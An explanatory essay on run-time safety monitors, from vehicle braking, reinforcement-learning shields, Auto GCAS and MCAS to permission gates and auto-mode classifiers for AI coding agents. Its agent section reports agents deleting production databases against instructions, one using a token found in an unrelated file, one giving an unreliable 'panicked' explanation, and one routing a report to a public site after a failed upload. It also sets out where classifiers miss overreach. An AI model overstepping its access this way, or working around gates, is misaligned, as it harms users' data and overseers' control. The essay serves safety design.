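The road surface matters most here. On a dry road with perfect sensors, a monitor that allowed for all four errors would brake about 14 metres too early, or nearly a second at this speed. Needless hard braking can cause a rear-end collision, so a larger margin is not always safer. Better information about grip would let the designer reduce both misses and false alarms.

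A warning would have to come earlier still. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car needs 41.25 metres to stop, even if the measurements are exact. At that distance the driver may already have seen the obstacle and be about to brake, so many of the warnings would be unnecessary.

### Shields for controllers that learn

Some controllers learn through reinforcement learning, in which they try actions and receive rewards for good results. Such a controller may have to crash many times before it learns to avoid crashing. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposes a shield that prevents unsafe actions both during training and afterwards.

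Designers give the shield's software a rule, such as "never go over the cliff", and a simplified model of the surroundings. Before training begins, the software works out the states from which the machine can keep to the rule whatever the surroundings do. The shield then removes any action that could lead out of those states.

Suppose a robot is moving along a row of squares towards a cliff. At each step it can raise its speed by one, hold it or lower it by one, and then it moves as many squares as its new speed. It is at speed 2, with five squares left. Speeding up would leave it with two squares, but it would need three to stop (two, then one), so the shield removes that action. The shield allows the other two actions, because the robot can stop in time after either.

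The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions before each choice, or correct an unsafe choice afterwards. Either way, it should forbid only actions that could endanger the machine. Like the gates in Ray's analysis, it can enforce only rules whose violations happen at a definite step.

The guarantee depends on the model. If the model leaves out ice, the shield will let a robot on ice go too fast. In tests where agents could observe only part of their surroundings, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) found that shielded agents learned faster than unshielded ones and, unlike them, never broke the safety rule. When the researchers removed the shield gradually, the agents performed nearly as well as those that kept it. But good performance does not guarantee safety, so this is a weak reason to remove a shield from a real machine.

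Shields have become easier to build. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model automatically from a simulated grid world, which is much easier to model than a road. In one of these worlds, the agent has to avoid lava on slippery ground. Even a careful move there may carry some risk, so the designer sets a threshold for how much is acceptable.

Correcting a learned controller's actions can also be less effective than correcting its inputs. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compared the two methods for controllers that keep small drones apart when satellite navigation is unreliable. Both methods used the same worst-case estimate of the drones' positions. Filtering the actions brought no measurable safety gain, while giving the controller the worst-case estimate as its input cut near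 midair collisions by 90 percent. The filter looked only one step ahead, so it interrupted avoidance manoeuvres that the controller had learned to make over several steps. Correcting the input would do little for a controller that had not already learned to avoid collisions.

### The aviation standard and a test on a fighter jet

Aviation engineers call these methods run-time assurance because they assure safety while the system is running. The standard for them, ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), sets requirements for an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function. These parts must meet the level of assurance required by a safety assessment, but the complex function they supervise need not. A manufacturer could therefore use car components whose source code is unavailable, or update the complex function after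 certification with less rework.

ASTM wrote the standard for drones, though it may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft. One of its worked examples is a machine-learning autopilot.

Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. Suppose the monitor and backup fail once in 100,000 interventions. If the controller needs an intervention once every 100 hours, an intervention will fail about once every 10 million hours, but if it needs one every minute, that rises to about once every 1,700 hours.

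Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report a test of a related method on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Their system, Guardrails, does not switch suddenly to a backup. It blends the pilot's command with a safe one:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The value of λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is far from a limit and rises to 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup can recover. Suppose λ is 0.75, the pilot's command is 0.4 g and the backup's is 1.2 g. The aircraft then receives a command of 1.0 g, which is enough for level flight.

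In five flights in September 2024, a human pilot tried to break the limits. In one test, the aircraft stayed between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. Other tests added a boundary on the map and limits of 0.2 and 4 g. Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points.

The aircraft still exceeded the g limits by fractions of a g, because its real response was more complicated than the model's. It also bounced gently near the altitude limits while the pilot pushed against them. A stronger blend would reduce the bouncing but leave the pilot with less control.

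These results are encouraging for a method that had not flown on a full-size aeroplane before. But five flights are too few to show much about rare failures, and Singletary heads a company that develops this kind of safety technology.

### The F-16's last-moment recovery

In May 2016, a student pilot in Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Warnings sounded in the cockpit, and an instructor in another aircraft shouted three times over the radio, but the pilot was unconscious and could not respond. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

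Auto GCAS continuously predicts the path of its recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. The manoeuvre is always to roll to wings level, then pull up at 5 g. The system applies the braking rule to this manoeuvre, starting the recovery when the predicted path touches the terrain plus a safety buffer.

Skoog, in *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, a NASA briefing on the project, lists the design criteria in order of priority:

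1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions comes last among the collision-avoidance system's priorities because a recovery based on a bad sensor reading could cause a crash. If the system wrongly sensed which way up the aircraft was, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that the system therefore inhibits itself when it cannot verify that reading. It fails open, which leaves the pilot no worse off than in an aircraft without the system.

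The second priority explains why the system acts so late. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and an early recovery would interrupt them. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers used the pilots' responses to set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last moment when recovery was possible. A recovery that started within this period did not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted. The aircraft in the 2016 dive descended at an average of more than 900 feet per second, so it would have lost at least 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds.

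One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues describe several features that helped pilots accept the system. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, turn the system off or select smaller safety buffers for low flying, and the display in front of them shows when a recovery begins and ends.

The US Air Force's Air Combat Command reports that tests of the system ending in 2010 included 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. By 2016, more than 600 F-16s had the system, and it had saved four pilots. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, later put the total at ten pilots and nine F-16s saved, according to Defence Blog. The F-35 has had the system since 2019, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory.

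The saves are good evidence that the system works, since a pilot who is unconscious in a steep dive has little chance of surviving without it. But a count of saves leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent and recoveries that pilots did not need.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) that could also act against the pilots' commands. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle became too large while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS turned the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

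The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On October 29, 2018, the sensor it was using on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS began pushing the nose down soon after takeoff. The captain countered it with the electric trim switches, which also move the stabiliser. Each time he did, MCAS stopped, waited five seconds and started again. The captain corrected it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, whose corrections were too short. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

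Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about half its nose-down travel. Two uncorrected activations could therefore take it close to its limit, where pulling back on the control column might not be enough to raise the nose. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the crew had to deal with an automatic mode they did not know existed.

Better information might well have saved flight 610. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight, which had the same bad sensor, had not heard of MCAS either, but they cut off power to the stabiliser's motor and landed safely at their destination. A crew who knew about MCAS would probably have cut the power sooner. The MAX was also supposed to show an alert when its two sensors disagreed, but because of a software error the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought. Indonesian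 investigators concluded that the missing alert had made it harder for mechanics to find the bad sensor before the fatal flight.

After the Lion Air accident, Boeing told airlines about MCAS and repeated the procedure for cutting off the stabiliser motor, but this did not prevent a second crash. On March 10, 2019, a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 just after takeoff, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The crew cut off the motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser's hand wheel. They apparently restored power to use the electric trim, and MCAS activated again. All 157 people on board died. A clearer display might have helped the crew act earlier or slow down, but it would not have stopped MCAS from acting on a false reading.

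In November 2020, the FAA mandated software changes to prevent this. MCAS now compares both sensors and switches itself off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can activate only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter with the control column. The redesign also made the disagreement alert standard.

With two sensors, the software can detect that they disagree but can't determine which one is wrong, so the only cautious response is to switch MCAS off. This is acceptable on the MAX because pilots can fly it safely without MCAS. An aircraft that depended on such a function to stay under control would need at least three sensors, so that one bad reading could not switch the function off.

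## Permission gates for AI agents

AI coding agents deleted the live databases of two software businesses, one in 2025 and one in 2026. Written instructions should have restrained both agents, but each had much more access than its task needed, and no gate checked either deletion.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a company whose platform builds and runs software from users' descriptions. Citing Lemkin's posts, Fortune reported that the agent deleted a database of records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change.

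The freeze seems to have been only an instruction, since no control stopped the command. The agent was working on the development version of the software but could also write to the production database, the one in live use. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed this and called it unacceptable. Replit then added the missing barrier between the development and production databases and began work on a planning mode in which the agent cannot touch live code.

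The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it. When asked why it had deleted the database, the agent said it had panicked. A language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true, so such explanations are weak evidence of what went wrong.

The second deletion happened on April 24, 2026, at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, described it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, a coding tool called Cursor running the model Claude Opus 4.6, encountered a credentials error while working in a test environment. It looked for another access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

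The limits here were Cursor's built-in instructions and PocketOS's project rules. The rule the agent later quoted forbade destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, so it did not strictly cover a database. The agent could still have broken a better-worded rule, because it too would have been only an instruction.

Crane and Railway agree that the token, which PocketOS had created to manage domain names, could delete everything. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict what a token could do. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed and that this one had access to the whole account. He conceded that Railway's design had not made the right choice obvious.

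Crane and Railway also disagreed about the backups. Crane believed the deletion had destroyed all the recent ones, and he restored a three-month-old copy. Railway says it keeps separate backups offsite and that the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware (2026) quotes Crane's April 27 update that Railway had recovered the data.

The missing check was a delay. Railway's dashboard already held deletions of this kind for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but its API deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the delay to the API. Crane had asked for a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself. A delay is probably more dependable, because it still helps when a tired person confirms without reading. It would also have shortened the outage, which Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*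 put at 30 hours.

### Four layers in a coding agent

Developers cannot enforce all their written rules through an agent's built-in controls. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that developers write in instruction files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By an automated count, the tool's built-in controls could cover 16.6 percent of the rules, but a comparison with human judgements suggested that the true share was well below that. The rule "Never commit secrets", for example, depends on what a file contains, which a permission pattern does not inspect.

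Coding agents therefore combine several kinds of protection:

| Layer | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Allow, refuse or ask about commands that match a pattern | A pattern cannot judge intent or content |
| Isolation | Keeps the agent to certain files and networks | Many tasks need access from outside the enclosure |
| Human prompts | Ask the user before a command runs | People stop reading them |
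| Classifier | Uses a second AI model to judge the remaining commands | The model misjudges some of them |

Isolation is the only layer that doesn't depend on recognising dangerous commands, because the agent cannot reach anything outside its sandbox. But someone has to configure it for each new capability, so many users rely on permission prompts or turn the checks off. In Claude Code, the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag turns them off.

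In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier replaces most permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described it as safer than skipping all checks but still recommended using it in isolated environments.

### How auto mode judges a command

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the order of the checks:

1. Tools that only read or search run immediately, as do commands that the user has allowed with a narrow rule.
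2. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, because the user can review them through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot mislead the classifier, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved a deletion. It also removes tool results, since an attacker may have planted instructions in them. If a web page contains instructions to send passwords to some address and the agent tries to follow them, the classifier receives the command, which the user did not request, but not the page.

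Withholding the agent's explanations and tool results from the classifier can hide whether an action was justified. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, for example, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. Anthropic tried including them, but the classifier then did worse at catching overreach. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that the user had plainly requested.

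The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. Only if it flags an action does the second stage reason through the case before deciding. Anthropic reported these results in March:

| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overreaching actions missed (of 52) | Simulated data thefts missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
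| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 810 of the first stage's 850 false blocks but lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17 percent miss rate is based on only about nine misses, so sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the shared history.

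Even if a classifier wrongly blocks only 0.4 percent of harmless actions, most of its blocks can be false. If 10 of every 10,000 actions overreach, the classifier would stop about eight of them, along with about 40 harmless actions, so only one block in six would be right. This is tolerable because a false block usually does little harm. The agent is told why the action was blocked and instructed to look for a safer way without trying to get around the block, and it often finds one.

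Auto mode returns decisions to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The session limit applies even when the blocks are spread out among ordinary actions. If no user is present, as when a script runs the agent overnight, the program stops.

These limits matter because each new attempt gives the classifier another chance to err. If it had an independent 17 percent chance of missing each dangerous command, at least one of three attempts would get through about 43 percent of the time. Its errors on similar commands are probably not independent, so the real figure may be lower.

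### What 1,053 testers approved

By August, Anthropic was confident enough in the classifier to make auto mode the default on most of its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the main experiment behind that decision. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

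The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The figures that Anthropic gives for their disagreements are enough to fill in the full comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If these testers had reviewed every command the classifier allowed, they would have stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous ones it missed. Adding a routine human prompt after the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, and would also have required a prompt for every harmless command the classifier allowed.

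The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 percent early in the session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Software developers call this approval fatigue, and it resembles what happens to clinicians who see too many drug alerts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic also found that users in general approve 97 percent of permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't show inattention, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer might approve even more. The experiment is much better evidence of inattention, since every planted command should have been refused.

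Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that the agent presented before starting work. They may read plans more carefully because plans are rarer and describe a purpose. But people also reject plans that are poor or incomplete, so the rejection rate does not measure how well they spot danger. It still suggests that people pay more attention to a few larger decisions than to hundreds of small ones.

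### How far the comparison can be trusted

Anthropic designed the study, chose the dangerous commands and sells the product that performed best. Its figures could still be right, but another group should repeat the experiment with commands that Anthropic did not choose.

The testers were also not working on their own projects. A developer who could lose a month of work has more reason to read a prompt, and knows which files matter. The testers may have assumed, correctly, that nothing bad would happen in an artificial environment. But real developers may work longer and see more prompts, so the study could also understate their fatigue.

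Testing with planted commands probably overstates how well the classifier catches real overreach. A command unrelated to the task stands out, while real overreach often looks like a reasonable next step. The classifier missed 11 percent of the planted commands, compared with 17 percent of the real overreaching actions in March. The two tests used different versions of the classifier, so the gap may have other causes. Anthropic's account of the experiment also omits the rate of false blocks, which makes the 89 percent catch rate hard to judge.

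Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, but no more strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The harm ratings also came from an AI model.

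The study supports the conclusion that the classifier does better than a person who clicks through prompts out of habit, but not that it does better than someone who carefully reviews a few important commands. Anthropic accepts this limit and still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Evidence from other researchers

Independent studies support the finding that people tire of prompts. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time and sometimes skipped review when in a hurry. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports of agents damaging files. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the agent had asked, but the prompt showed a command whose effect the user could not judge. For example, a prompt to run a setup script does not show what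 the script will do.

Prompts can work better when they are fewer and describe the action's effect. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. Each prompt described the action in plain language and included any recipient or amount of money involved.

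| Who decided | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 59.6% |
| An AI reviewer, which allowed the action or asked the participant | 53.9% |
| Rules that the participant wrote in advance | 39.6% |

People who reviewed every action blocked more than four times the share that Anthropic's testers did. But the tasks differed greatly, and 18 prompts may be too few to cause fatigue.

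The AI reviewer detected all seven overreaching actions but only warned the participants, who still approved 46 percent of the actions. Auto mode blocks first and falls back on the user after repeated blocks, so this weakness affects it mainly at that point. The user may then be as inattentive as the participants were. However, a prompt after three blocks is unusual, and it might get more attention if it showed what the classifier had refused and why.

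Rules written in advance did worst, mostly because participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was about to act. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions the agent asked about. Yan added some participants to this group after random assignment had ended, so its result is somewhat less reliable than the others.

The first independent test of auto mode had much worse results than Anthropic's. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the agent on 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the exact target, extent or risk was not. The classifier missed 81 percent of the unsafe actions, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*.

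The order of the checks was part of the cause. Machine Heart reports that 93 of the 253 actions that changed something were file edits, which ran without reaching the classifier. If an agent can do the same damage by editing a file as by running a command, checking only commands does not provide complete mediation.

| Test of auto mode | What it had to stop | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Real overreaching actions | 17% |
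| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | Unsafe actions in ambiguous tasks | 81% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Clearly dangerous planted commands | 11% |

The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous tasks, so the 81 percent is not an estimate for everyday use. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) points out that the ambiguity also affects the count of false blocks, since waiting may be the right decision when the user's permission is unclear. The test also predates the improvements Anthropic announced in August. Even so, the result is consistent with Anthropic's own finding that consent is the hardest thing for the classifier to judge, and users routinely give vague instructions.

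Two outside firms tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research, an AI safety firm, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the classifier, it missed 7 percent of these attacks, down from 12 percent. Anthropic had used some of these attacks to make the improvements, but the classifier also did better on a set that Anthropic had not used.

Trajectory Labs tested attacks hidden in material that the agent reads. Against Anthropic's newest models, 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded without auto mode and none succeeded with it. The models themselves provided nearly all of the protection, so the test provides little evidence about auto mode's gate. The effect of a gate was clearer in OpenAI's agent, Codex, where the Auto-review gate cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03 to 5.83 percent. OpenAI has since released a newer version of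 Auto-review.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of AI tools, said he would love to believe Anthropic's results but wanted more independent confirmation.

### Other ways to build the gate

A classifier that judges tool calls cannot detect what a misleading tool really does. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) gives the example of a tool that checks a code change, as described, but also silently deletes a system file. The tool call looks harmless. The paper's gate checks the requests that every program makes to the operating system, so it can block the deletion and let the rest of the tool's work continue.

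In tests with 340 attacks, AgentBouncer reduced their success rate from 99.41 to 10.59 percent. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did without the gate, but each took about 47 seconds longer on average. Joos and Pradel also mention reports of agents attacking outside parties, so a gate's failures can harm people who never chose to use an agent.

Unlike auto mode, AgentBouncer gives its judging model the agent's reason for each tool call. The reason can explain why the agent needs an unusual file, but an agent manipulated by an attacker might give a persuasive false reason. This risk may be smaller here because the judge can compare the reason with what the program is actually trying to do. No published test has compared the two approaches on the same attacks, so it is unclear which is better.

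The system in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) can roll back a blocked command and return the reason to the agent. Rollback works for file changes, but it cannot recall an email or a payment.

### What users can see

Users need to know which mode an agent is in to understand why they aren't seeing prompts. In manual mode, the agent has done nothing that needs approval, but in auto mode, it may have run hundreds of commands that the classifier allowed.

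A change in the starting mode has made this mistake easier to make. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 2026 interactive sessions began in auto mode on every plan, while sessions started by a script still began in manual mode. Also, when a main agent in auto mode starts a helper agent, any other mode the user has set for the helper does not apply. The screen should show the mode in force for each agent, since the settings file may show a different one.

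Broad allow rules are harder to notice than the mode. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Five percent allowed every command. Another 43 percent allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or contact a server. It is unclear whether the last two figures are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. Either about a quarter or about half of users had therefore effectively switched off the prompts for shell commands, probably meaning only to save a few clicks.

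Auto mode ignores these broad rules but leaves them in the settings file, so they apply again as soon as the user changes mode. Someone who switches from auto to manual before a risky job probably expects more protection, but if an old rule allows Python, any Python program will run without a prompt or a check by the classifier. The agent software should list the active broad rules whenever the user leaves auto mode. It should also offer to let a rule expire, for the same reason that a factory bypass needs a time limit.

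Other tools let users limit an approval when they give it. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes how Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI, another coding agent, let users approve either a single action or similar actions for a session or longer. The study also suggests that prompts should show whether the user could undo the action. That would help people focus on the commands that matter most.

Users should also be able to see what the gate has blocked. When auto mode blocks a command, the agent usually tries another approach, so a user who looks only at the finished work may never learn that it tried something dangerous. A list at the end of the session could show each blocked command, the reason, and what the agent did instead. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, only about 10 percent of sessions included any block, so the list would seldom be long.

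The classifier is designed never to approve the most serious actions, such as sending private code to an outside address. To proceed, the user must run the command personally or leave auto mode. Running it personally is better because it bypasses the classifier for only that action, whereas leaving auto mode removes the classifier from everything that follows.

### Whether to tell the agent why

An agent that learns only that a command failed may treat the block as a fault and try again, as the Therac-25's operators did when they pressed "P". Telling the agent why the command was blocked, as the gates in the airline-booking experiment did, helps it choose a permitted alternative or ask the user.

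The reason given for a block can also help the agent get around it. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for other paths after a refusal. Often this is what the user wants, but the other path may do the same harm. At Anthropic, an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public website instead. No gate had refused the upload, but a blocked agent could respond in the same way.

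When a permission gate blocks an action, it should tell the agent which limit applies and what would make the action acceptable, for example "This deletes production data, and the user has to approve it". It does not need to reveal how it detected the problem. The same check should apply to the next attempt, whichever tool the agent uses. The user should see the same reason as the agent.
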